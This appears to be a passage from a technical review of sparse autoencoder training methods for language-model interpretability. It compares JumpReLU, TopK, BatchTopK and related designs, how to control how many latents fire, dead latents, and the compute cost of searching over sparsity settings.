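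Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked whether the latents were interpretable. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and gave the three methods similar scores. With only 135 latents per method, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation. The methods' average scores differed slightly, and scores varied far more among the latents within each method. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it takes less compute to train, since it needs neither TopK's sorting step nor the Gated design's extra loss term.

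The published results all came from one model and very long training runs, and the method turned out to be hard to use with less data. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from the project behind *Sparse but Wrong*, describes the original recipe as needing about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and changing λ seemed to have no effect. The recipe also never worked on small artificial datasets. This is one practitioner's experience, but such a narrow window would be expected to make the thresholds move slowly. According to the post, most people use BatchTopK instead because it is much easier to train.

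*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) includes a small comparison of JumpReLU, BatchTopK and TopK on a one-layer language model. All three were set to 256 active latents, with JumpReLU trained using a penalty on the distance from that target. JumpReLU ended with an average L0 of 269.5 and an explained variance of 0.921, compared with 0.951 for BatchTopK and 0.900 for TopK. It therefore used about 5% more latents than BatchTopK and still reconstructed less well. The runs covered only about 10 million activations, and 256 latents is an eighth of the dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about long runs with much sparser autoencoders.

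### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

In January 2025 Anthropic published a training recipe by Conerly and colleagues that keeps the JumpReLU function but changes the penalty, the gradients and the bandwidth. The sparsity term is

λ·(tanh(4z₁‖d₁‖) + tanh(4z₂‖d₂‖) + … + tanh(4zₘ‖dₘ‖))

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at one. If the decoder vector has length one, the penalty is 0.38λ for a latent value of 0.1, 0.96λ for a value of 0.5, and almost exactly λ for a value of 3. For all but small values, the penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents and causes almost no shrinkage. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested the idea in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning* in February 2024, in response to the shrinkage that L1 causes.

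Unlike a count, tanh has a nonzero slope wherever a latent is active, although the slope is tiny for large values. Anthropic also uses the gradient from the straight-through estimator to train every parameter of the autoencoder, whereas the original recipe used it only for the thresholds. The encoder and decoder can therefore help make the latents sparse.

A second, much smaller penalty acts on latents that don't fire, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents. It grows with how far a latent falls below its threshold. The published formula measures this distance from the latent's value, which is zero for every inactive latent. Anthropic calls the term the "pre-act loss", so the formula was probably meant to use the score before the threshold, and this is worth checking before implementing it. The penalty's weight is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because nearly all latents are inactive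 on any given token.

The bandwidth is 2 for activations with an average length of √n. For a model with 2,304 coordinates, this is equivalent to a bandwidth of roughly 0.04 when the mean squared length is one, about 40 times the original bandwidth. The conversion is approximate because Anthropic lets the decoder lengths vary. The logarithm of each threshold starts at 0.1, so the initial threshold is about 1.1 and the first window runs from 0.1 to 2.1.

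Anthropic uses a λ of around 10 and calls 20 a reasonable default. At the start of training, the encoder's offsets let about 10,000 latents fire on each input. The penalty weight rises linearly from zero over the whole of training, so a trainer who stops halfway has reached only half the intended weight and can't tell from the result what the final L0 would be.

Anthropic published no benchmarks with the recipe and says it hadn't extensively tested the individual choices. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the recipe behaves much like L1 training. Changing λ changes L0 without requiring a huge number of tokens, and the recipe also works on artificial data, where L0 tends to settle near the true value. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained this way outperformed BatchTopK at high L0 in sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect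 a concept from a few latents. The wider window may well be why λ takes effect sooner, since many more tokens contribute to each threshold. But the post tested the recipe only as a whole, so the new penalty could be just as important.

### What the released suites use

Three large public collections of autoencoders use JumpReLU. Google DeepMind trained *Gemma Scope* on Gemma 2 and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), on the Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All three keep the original bandwidth of 0.001 but control L0 in different ways.

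| Suite | Sparsity penalty | Target for L0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | λ times the count | None; the trainers sweep λ |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Squared distance of the count from a target, plus a penalty on frequent latents | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Count penalty "with a target"; exact form not given | 80 or 160 |

*Gemma Scope* offers several sparsity levels for each site, more than 2,000 autoencoders in all, with L0 values that depend on how each run turned out. The successor aims at 10 and 100 active latents for autoencoders on every layer, and at 10, 50 and 150 on four selected layers of each model. With L* as the target, its penalty is

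λ·(2/L*)·(L0 − L*)²

McDougall and colleagues chose the factor 2/L* so that, when L0 is twice the target, the penalty would have about the same slope as the plain count penalty with the same λ. But the slope of the printed formula at that point is 4λ instead of λ, so anyone who copies it may apply a penalty four times as strong as intended. A factor of 1/(2L*) would give the match they describe.

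The formula also penalizes each token's count separately, which discourages the variation between inputs that JumpReLU is supposed to allow. In the earlier example, four tokens have 20, 35, 60 and 85 active latents, an average of 50. With a target of 50, a penalty on the average would be zero, but the squared distances of the individual counts from the target average 612.5. Because the thresholds are the same for every token, training can reduce the variation only indirectly, for instance by raising the thresholds of latents that fire mostly on complicated text. Averaging the counts over the batch before comparing them with the target would avoid the problem.

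The 2024 JumpReLU paper had already tried a target in a slightly different form, λ·(L0/L* − 1)². With λ = 1, autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B ended close to their targets, and the sparsity–reconstruction curve was similar to that of the plain penalty. He et al. probably used the same form. They give the plain penalty, λ·L0, but report training with λ = 1 and a target. If their activations had a mean squared length of one, as in *Gemma Scope*, the plain penalty with λ = 1 would switch off nearly every latent, because the rule c² > λ would require a coefficient greater than the typical length of the whole activation.

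*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the thresholds released with *Gemma Scope* for Gemma 2 2B and finds that they seem to increase with depth. This may be because later layers have more interference, or just because their activations are larger. *Gemma Scope* rescales its autoencoders after training to accept raw activations, which also rescales the thresholds.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

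Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders do. These latents tend to be less interpretable, and a latent that fires so often is unlikely to represent a narrow concept. The penalty is a plausible cause. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to a latent's value on every token where it fires, so a strong and frequent latent adds a lot to the loss. A count penalty adds the same λ for a value of 10 as for a value of 0.1.

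Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in any of these autoencoders were this frequent, but 0.06% of 131,000 is about 79 latents. If each fires on at least 10% of tokens, an average of about eight or more are active on each token. All of these autoencoders had an average L0 below 100, so frequent latents can make up a noticeable share of the latents active on each token. The comparison also depends on the cut-off. Gated autoencoders had as many latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU autoencoders did, and considerably more at higher L0.

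Training a sparser autoencoder reduces the share of very frequent latents, which falls close to zero at low L0, but it also worsens reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues instead add a second penalty on frequent latents. A latent's frequency is the average of its on-off value over a batch, so the same straight-through estimator provides a gradient for it. A strong version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

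They don't report how much this worsened reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that such a penalty might move JumpReLU's curve back towards the Gated autoencoders' curve, which could already be close to the best possible without very frequent latents. The benefit is also uncertain. McDougall and colleagues found in automated tests on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that higher-frequency latents were only slightly less interpretable than others. If a frequent latent carries information that the language model uses on many tokens, removing it may only spread that information over several rarer latents.

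## What a search over sparsity settings costs, and how to avoid it

A trainer who misses the intended L0 with a penalty method has to train again with a different λ. For one autoencoder this means a few extra runs. For a collection that covers a whole language model, each extra setting applies to every autoencoder in the collection:

total cost = settings × layers × sites × widths × cost of one run + cost of evaluating every result

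Suppose a trainer wants autoencoders at three sites in each of a model's 26 layers, at two dictionary widths. One sparsity setting takes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 runs, and six settings take 936. Using one setting instead of six cuts the number of runs to a sixth, the reduction that Yao and colleagues claim for AdaptiveK.

The compute needed for evaluation grows at the same rate. *Gemma Scope* measures how much each autoencoder raises the language model's loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Evaluating 936 autoencoders this way means running the language model on nearly 2 billion tokens. Repeating runs with different random seeds would multiply that total by the number of seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, point out that several *SAEBench* scores are so noisy that telling similar methods apart takes many seeds, which often requires too much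 compute for autoencoders trained on language models.

### What published sweeps cost

The 156 autoencoders in the example match the core set that Google DeepMind trained for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B as part of *Gemma Scope*. The collection covers the 42 layers of the 9B model in the same way, and has about five sparsity levels for each of more than 400 combinations of layer, site and width. Each training run used 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and its stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes).

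A training run computes activations with the language model and uses them to update the autoencoder. Only the updates have to be repeated for each sparsity setting. Google DeepMind found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Training runs for the same layer and site also drew their data from shared servers, which spread the disk reads across the runs. If the researchers had known the exact settings in advance, computing activations as needed might have been better, so part of the storage cost came from having to search over settings.

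Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to update an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on a batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Training at five sparsity levels would occupy the chips for about five days at a single site, and about 630 days at all 126 sites of the 9B model.

Some training methods, such as end-to-end training, prevent autoencoders from sharing activations. End-to-end training runs the language model on the autoencoder's reconstructions and penalises changes in its predictions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a model's middle layer then takes up to 48 times the usual compute. The extra passes through the model multiply the compute by four, running the whole model instead of stopping halfway doubles it, and collecting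 activations separately for each autoencoder multiplies it by six.

Sweeps take much less compute on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known features, and training one autoencoder on 200 million of these activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. If the L0 values were five apart, the sweep would have taken 175 runs and roughly 44 to 58 GPU-hours.

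### Hitting a target and choosing one

Researchers run sweeps for two reasons. The first is to find the λ that produces a chosen average L0, such as 50, which can take several attempts. The second is to choose the L0 itself, for example by training autoencoders at 20, 50 and 100 and comparing them.

TopK and BatchTopK set the count directly, which solves only the first trainer's problem. If a penalty method needs two attempts per target, training the collection in the example for one known target takes 312 runs, compared with 156 for TopK. Comparing six targets still takes 936 runs with TopK, and 1,872 with the penalty method if it has to hit every target exactly.

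Often the search doesn't have to hit an exact L0. Training with six values of λ gives six points on a sparsity–reconstruction curve, and researchers can interpolate between them to estimate the error at the L0 they want. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to compare TopK with other methods at an L0 of 128. An exact L0 matters more when the latents themselves are under study, because interpolation doesn't produce a dictionary to examine.

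### Adjusting λ during the run

A trainer with a known target can let a program change λ as training goes on. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* keeps a multiplier m, so that the weight in the loss is λm, and updates it after every batch:

1. It measures the batch's average L0 and mixes it into a running average, with a weight of 0.01 for the new value and 0.99 for the old average. This removes most of the noise between batches.
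2. It calculates how much the running average has just changed and smooths that too, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The result shows whether L0 is rising or falling.
3. It checks whether L0 is moving towards the target. If so, it sets a gain g to 0.01, and otherwise to 1.
4. It computes a step size, Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × relative error), where the relative error is the distance from the target divided by the target.
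5. It multiplies m by 1 + Δ if L0 is too high, or by 1 − Δ if L0 is too low, and keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

Suppose the target L0 is 25 and the running average is stuck at 30. The relative error is 0.2, so Δ is about 0.00029, and λ rises by a third over 1,000 batches. Once L0 starts to fall, the gain drops to 0.01, and another 1,000 batches at the same error would raise λ by only 0.3%. This slowdown is needed because L0 responds to λ with a delay, so a controller that kept raising λ quickly until L0 reached 25 would raise it too far.

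The tanh function limits the step when L0 is far from the target and makes it shrink with the error when L0 is close. Even at the maximum step, raising λ a hundredfold takes about 15,000 batches, or 8% of the roughly 195,000 batches in a *SynthSAEBench* run. The controller would be too slow for a very short run. In the 122 steps that Yao and colleagues used, it would have changed λ by less than 4%.

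For L1 autoencoders, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise λ linearly over the first third of training, then turn on the controller. For JumpReLU autoencoders, they turn on the controller immediately, with an initial weight of 1. In both cases, the learning rate falls to zero over the last third of training, so λ should settle before then, while the autoencoder can still respond to it.

Karvonen used a simpler rule, which raises the L1 weight by 0.1% after a training step where L0 is too high and lowers it by 0.1% otherwise. The weight never settles completely, because the adjustment doesn't shrink near the target, but Karvonen found the rule effective and stable for holding L0 constant while fine-tuning existing autoencoders. That is easier than finding the right weight from a poor first guess.

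### Penalising the distance from a target

The target can also go into the loss itself, as in the JumpReLU penalty λ·(L0/L* − 1)², where L* is the target. The extra penalty for one more active latent is then approximately

2λ(L0 − L*) / L*²

This is positive above the target and negative below it, so λ no longer decides where L0 ends up, only how strongly the loss pulls L0 towards L*. At the target itself the pull is zero. But another active latent would usually still reduce the reconstruction error a little, so training settles slightly above the target, at the point where the two effects balance. If one more latent reduces the squared error by r, then

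L0 = L* + rL*² / (2λ)

With L* = 50, λ = 1 and r = 0.001, the average L0 settles at 51.25. With L* = 200 and the same r, it settles at 220, although r will usually be smaller when so many latents are already active. A larger λ reduces the gap between L0 and the target. The *SynthSAEBench* controller avoids this gap because it keeps raising λ while L0 is above the target. It also only has to measure L0, whereas a penalty on L0 requires a gradient, such as one from JumpReLU's straight-through estimator.

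In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing autoencoders with a target penalty. They still had to calibrate the target, repeating the run up to three times. In their main results, the final counts were within 2% of those they wanted.

The miss can be much larger. When Baker and Li trained ordinary JumpReLU autoencoders, L0 ended about 5% above the target, which is the direction the formula predicts. They also trained variational versions, in which the encoder adds random noise to each latent before the threshold decides whether it is active:

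| Initial noise scale | Average L0 (target 256) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.78 |
| 0.14 | 268 | 0.71 |
| 0.22 | 331 | 0.63 |
| 0.37 | 203 | 0.47 |
| 0.61 | 122 | 0.34 |

The average L0 varied little from seed to seed, so chance differences between runs can't explain this. According to Baker and Li, strong noise pushes scores below their thresholds faster than the penalty can lower the thresholds to compensate. Ordinary sparse autoencoders add no such noise, and the experiment covers one layer of one small model, so a trainer shouldn't normally expect counts of 122 and 203. But they do show that putting a target in the loss doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

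The same experiment shows how a missed target can spoil a comparison. Baker and Li asked whether autoencoders reconstruct better when their choice of latents is more stable, meaning that two passes over the same token, with different noise, activate mostly the same latents. Across all ten noise levels they tried, stability and explained variance had a correlation of 0.96, but this came from the three levels where L0 had drifted furthest. Across the other seven, where L0 stayed between 240 and 320, the correlation was −0.55.

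### Training one autoencoder for several counts

None of this helps a trainer who doesn't know the target L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try to find it within a single run by changing L0 every 100 steps and measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another. The similarity takes many steps to respond to a change and is noisy in the meantime, so the search can overshoot or swing back and forth. They therefore start with L0 too high and lower it slowly.

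Another approach is to train one autoencoder that works at many counts and choose the count afterwards. A TopK autoencoder can partly do this already, since a user can train it with k = 50 and then keep only the 20 highest scores. When Gao and colleagues raised the count on a trained autoencoder, reconstruction improved steadily until slightly past the k used in training, then became substantially worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k.

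Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the reconstruction errors at two or more counts. With the loss

error at k + (error at 4k) / 8

and k = 32, each input is reconstructed once from its 32 highest-scoring latents and once from its 128 highest, and the second error gets an eighth of the weight. This was enough to make reconstruction improve with the count over the whole range they tested. The price was slightly worse reconstruction at k itself than with ordinary TopK training.

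Gao and colleagues found that training an L1 autoencoder with a low penalty and then keeping only the highest-scoring latents sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty that gave a similar L0. Shrinkage is a likely reason, because a lower penalty shrinks the remaining activations less. One run with a low λ may therefore replace several runs with higher values, at least for a rough curve.

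Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, extend the idea to every count up to a maximum K. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, sorts an input's active latents from strongest to weakest and adds their contributions one at a time. If the strongest latents have values 3.0 and 1.5 and directions d₁ and d₄, the first two reconstructions are b + 3.0d₁ and b + 3.0d₁ + 1.5d₄. The loss is the average squared error of all K reconstructions:

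L = (1/K) · (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

A running sum produces all K reconstructions in a single pass, because each adds only one term to the previous one. In a speed test with K = 128, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an equally optimised TopK step.

Balagansky and colleagues trained one such autoencoder, with K = 128 and 65,536 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with K set to 32, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU autoencoders trained at several penalty weights. At every number of active latents up to 128, the single autoencoder reconstructed activations at least as well as the separate ones. Each run used a billion tokens, and the project took about 20 days of H100 time, including preliminary experiments.

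The latents also seemed to stay interpretable at higher counts. In an automated test, a language model explained them nearly as accurately at a count of 128 as at 32, while TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders scored lower when trained at 128 than when trained at 32. Lowering the count after training also left fewer latents almost unused than it did in TopK or BatchTopK autoencoders trained at 128.

Computing the loss at every eighth count gave the same results as using all 128 terms. Using only counts 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction significantly worse below 128 but better above it. That version resembles Multi-TopK, so a trainer who wants good results at many low counts probably needs more than two or three terms.

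Neither method can be expected to do well outside the range it was trained for. HierarchicalTopK's advantage over separate training ends at 128, while the BatchTopK autoencoders keep improving up to 512. The evidence for HierarchicalTopK is also limited to one language model, one text dataset and automated scores.

A bigger drawback is that every count shares one dictionary. Separate runs at 32 and 128 can learn different directions, and comparing those directions may be the reason for the sweep. With HierarchicalTopK, changing the count only changes how many of the same directions are used. Its loss also rewards good reconstruction from a single latent, which Gao and colleagues note is a poor goal in itself. With enough latents, an autoencoder could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, without separating any concepts. HierarchicalTopK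 gives the single-latent term only 1/128 of the weight, but *Sparse but Wrong* argues that very low counts encourage feature mixing. If so, the terms for low counts could also affect the directions used at higher counts.

### Fine-tuning an existing autoencoder

A trainer who already has one good autoencoder can also adapt it to a different number of active features (L0). Yin and colleagues start from a released autoencoder, copy its weights and replace its activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds 20 parameters. They then train all the parameters for another 10,000 steps, with a penalty on the distance from a target L0. This takes 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the number used in the original training, and roughly 18 minutes for Pythia-160M or 22 minutes for Gemma-2-2B on one consumer graphics card.

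In most of their experiments, the target is the original autoencoder's own L0, but for Pythia-160M they also fine-tuned one ReLU, one JumpReLU and one TopK autoencoder to several different targets each. If that works generally, six sparsity levels would take one full run plus six short ones, equivalent to 1.24 full runs instead of six. Even if every level needs three repeats to hit its target, the total is 1.96 full runs. The 936 runs in the example would fall to the equivalent of 193, or 306 with the repeats.

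The fine-tuned version of the ReLU autoencoder matched the original's error with about half as many active latents. Most of that gain seems to come from the new activation function. On the same layer and at an unchanged L0 of about 122, fine-tuning a ReLU autoencoder without changing its activation function reduced the error only from 2.60 to 2.54, while training the activation function as well reduced it to 1.69. For JumpReLU and TopK, the improvements were small whether or not the activation function was trained. The plots compare each set of fine-tuned autoencoders only with the one they started from, so they don't show whether training from scratch at each new target would have given better dictionaries.

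Changing the loss during fine-tuning may make it necessary to search for λ again. Karvonen fine-tuned autoencoders on a mixture of squared error and the difference in the language model's predictions, which differed in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000. An old λ would have a different effect under the new loss, so Karvonen rescaled the prediction term on every batch to equal the squared error and averaged the two, which kept the total at its old size. L0 still drifted somewhat, so the 0.1% controller was needed.

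That fine-tuning used only the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens and removed 20 to 50% of the extra prediction loss that the reconstructions cause. It worked less well for the sparsest autoencoder (k = 20), which hadn't finished converging. On *SAEBench* some scores rose and others fell, so better predictions didn't reliably mean better latents.

Fine-tuning may also change too little. In a separate test, Karvonen allowed only very simple (rank-two) changes to the autoencoder's weight matrices and still got more than half of the improvement in prediction loss. Much of what fine-tuning corrects therefore seems to be a simple error common to the whole autoencoder, which can be corrected without learning new directions. If a badly wrong L0 caused the dictionary to mix features, a short run at a better L0 may leave much of the mixing in place. Yin and colleagues checked only that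 simple classifiers using the full dictionary stayed as accurate (93.71%, compared with 93.69% for the original ReLU autoencoder), but such classifiers can work well even when individual latents are mixed.

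## Setting the number of active latents directly, per input or per batch

Controllers and target penalties adjust the training loss until the average L0 reaches its target. The autoencoder's architecture can instead limit the number of active latents directly. The encoder scores every latent as before, but keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity term, because at most k latents can be active whatever the weights are.

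In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) used this design on small images such as handwritten digits, about a decade before it was applied to language models. Classical sparse coding was slow because it ran a new search for every image. The sparsity penalties then common for autoencoders made each hidden unit activate rarely across the dataset, but a single image could still activate many units. Keeping only the k largest activations takes one matrix multiplication and a sort, and it limits every image to at most k active units.

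Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which this shortcut finds the right directions. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k directions from the dictionary, and let μ be the largest overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between any two directions. The k highest scores belong to the right directions if

kμ ≤ smallest coefficient / (2 × largest coefficient)

With μ = 0.01, the largest coefficient can be up to five times the smallest when k = 10, and all the coefficients have to be equal when k = 50. Any 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.019, so a dictionary of that size can't reach μ = 0.01, and the guarantee can't extend beyond k = 25. TopK may still find the right latents at larger k, but this has to be tested experimentally.

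### TopK on language models

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. The encoder and the loss are

z = TopK(W(x − b))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The count k doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation grows by a factor of 10, so does every score, and the same k latents still have the highest scores. A trainer can therefore reuse k = 32 on another layer or model and still get 32 active latents, whereas reusing a penalty weight can give a different number.

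Shrinkage should disappear too, since this loss has no term that penalizes large latent values. Gao and colleagues tested this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the values that would reconstruct each input best. In ReLU autoencoders, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected with an L1 penalty, but in TopK autoencoders they were not. Even with the best values, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed inputs less well than TopK ones, so TopK must also have chosen better latents or learned better directions.

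Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs on GPT-2 small: ReLU, Gated, and ProLU, an early relative of JumpReLU that also learns thresholds. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. With 131,072 latents, TopK's reconstructions harmed GPT-2's predictions the least when they replaced its activations. The comparison is good evidence against the plain L1 penalty. It doesn't rank the methods in use now, because it predates the JumpReLU training method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which later matched or slightly beat TopK.

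Gao and colleagues also described each latent by short patterns of tokens and tested how well these predicted its activity. At a similar L0, the patterns matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and lost less than a tenth in precision. One likely reason is that TopK removes the weak activations that ReLU lets through, which often have little to do with a latent's main pattern.

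### Latents that never reach the top k

A latent that is outside the top k on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and, as with ReLU, may never recover. Makhzani and Frey saw this on handwritten digits with k = 15. In the first few passes over the data, training assigned single hidden units to whole groups of images. Those units kept being selected afterwards, and the others stopped learning. Makhzani and Frey addressed this by starting at k = 100, where every unit has a fair chance of selection, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

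The problem grows with the dictionary. In a test with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% died if they did nothing to prevent it. They used two countermeasures. One was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The other was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which works as follows:

1. The program flags every latent that hasn't been active for 10 million tokens.
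2. It computes what the ordinary reconstruction misses, e = x − x̂.
3. It takes the flagged latents with the highest scores on that input, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of the missing part.
4. It adds ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

The gradient thus pushes a dead latent towards reconstructing something the live latents miss, and its score may rise enough to enter the top k. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to training compute. With both countermeasures, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. The auxiliary weight of 1/32 is another setting, but it needs far less tuning than λ. Both terms are squared errors, so their balance doesn't shift with the scale of the activations, and Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to the exact value.

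### What a fixed count costs

Gao and colleagues called the requirement of exactly k latents on every token "likely suboptimal" and said that a limit on the average would be better. A small example shows why. Suppose a dictionary has four directions of length one, all at right angles, and two inputs are sums of those directions:

- Input A has coefficients 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2.
- Input B has coefficients 4, 3, 3 and 2.

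Because the directions are at right angles, leaving out a latent with coefficient c adds c² to the squared error. TopK with k = 2 keeps the coefficients 5 and 1 for A, and 4 and 3 for B. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 for A and 3² + 2² = 13 for B, or 13.29 in total.

If we instead keep the four largest coefficients across both inputs, A keeps only the 5, and B keeps 4, 3 and 3. The average is still two latents per input, and the error is 1.29 for A and 4 for B, or 5.29 in total. TopK used a latent on A that reduced the error by 1, while a third latent on B would have reduced it by 9.

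The gain is uneven. The reconstruction misses 5% of A's squared length, up from 1%, and 11% of B's, down from 34%. Anyone who cares mainly about inputs like A would be slightly worse off.

### Pooling the count across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) turned the pooled rule into a training method. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. The paper's experiments used batches of 4,096 inputs. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, the encoder produces about 50 million scores per batch, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them. The loss is the squared error plus TopK's auxiliary loss.

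BatchTopK is closely related to a penalty on the number of active latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the relation using Lagrange multipliers, which replace a limit on a quantity with a penalty on it. Under TopK each input has its own penalty λ per active latent, while under BatchTopK all inputs in a batch share one. In the example, a count penalty keeps a latent when c² > λ, so any λ between 4 and 9 gives the pooled selection for both inputs. To get two latents each, A would need a λ between 0.25 and 1, while B would need a λ of 9 and a way to break the tie between its two 3s. BatchTopK therefore replaces a search for λ with a selection that implicitly sets λ for each batch.

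After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooled rule. Bussmann and colleagues set it by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of several batches. At inference, the autoencoder sets every score below that average to zero. In the example, the smallest surviving value is 3. If it were 2.6 in a second batch, the threshold would be 2.8, and A would still activate one latent and B three when each arrived alone. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all latents have the same threshold.

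The example suggests that letting the count vary should help, but replacing TopK with a threshold only after ordinary TopK training doesn't bring the same benefit. When Gao and colleagues did this, the autoencoder reconstructed as well as with TopK at average counts up to the k used in training, and worse above it. This is probably because the encoder and dictionary had already adapted to a fixed count, in which case the count has to vary during training as well.

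### The BatchTopK experiments

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens per run. They used four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 and a single size of 16,384 on Gemma, and set k to 16, 32 and 64. They measured reconstruction error and the increase in the language model's prediction loss.

On GPT-2, BatchTopK mostly beat TopK on both measures across dictionary sizes at k = 32, and with 12,288 latents, it also did better at the other values of k. It beat TopK on Gemma as well. BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2. On Gemma, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every k but harmed the model's predictions less only at k = 16.

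Bussmann and colleagues may have understated JumpReLU's performance, because they used the original narrow bandwidth, which seems to need longer training runs than theirs. Their result therefore supports BatchTopK for runs of moderate length, where easy tuning matters most, but doesn't show which method would perform better with more data.

It is unclear whether BatchTopK outperformed TopK by giving complex inputs more latents. Some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens with the lowest counts were mostly the marker at the start of each sequence, which carries almost no information. But this marker can explain only a little of the gain. With k = 32, cutting its count from 32 to 1 in a full-length sequence of 128 tokens frees 31 latents, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens. Most of the gain must come from differences among ordinary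 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues didn't examine whether those with high counts were more complex by any other measure. They also didn't test whether people can interpret the latents, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar.

### Latents with quotas

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently reached nearly the same rule by treating sparsity as an allocation problem. The scores form a table with one row for each token and one column for each latent. The trainer can keep at most M cells nonzero and wants to choose them to minimize reconstruction error. Finding the best choice is hard, so Ayonrinde assumes that cells with higher scores matter more, and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic.

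TopK picks the k highest scores in each token's row. Mutual Choice picks the M highest scores in the whole table, as BatchTopK does. Feature Choice picks the highest scores in each latent's column, so that each latent is active on a set number of tokens. The number of active latents per token can then vary, while the trainer decides how often each latent fires.

Suppose the coefficients of A and B are the scores of the same four latents, in the order given. Each rule below keeps four cells:

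| Rule | Kept for A | Kept for B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, two latents per input | 5, 1 | 4, 3 | 13.29 |
| Mutual Choice or BatchTopK | 5 | 4, 3, 3 | 5.29 |
| Feature Choice, quotas 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3, 3, 2 | 17.29 |
| Feature Choice, quotas 2, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 4, 3, 3 | 5.29 |

Equal quotas give the worst result. The first latent is useful on both inputs but can fire on only one, and the fourth must fire on one input even though its best score is only 2. Quotas that match how often each latent is useful remove the problem.

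Ayonrinde based the quotas on the frequencies of latents in autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues. These frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. The quota of the latent with frequency rank i is proportional to 1/(i + β), with β at about 6.8 for GPT-2 small, so the most frequent latent fires on about 129 times as many tokens as the thousandth. Autoencoders with these quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than those with equal quotas.

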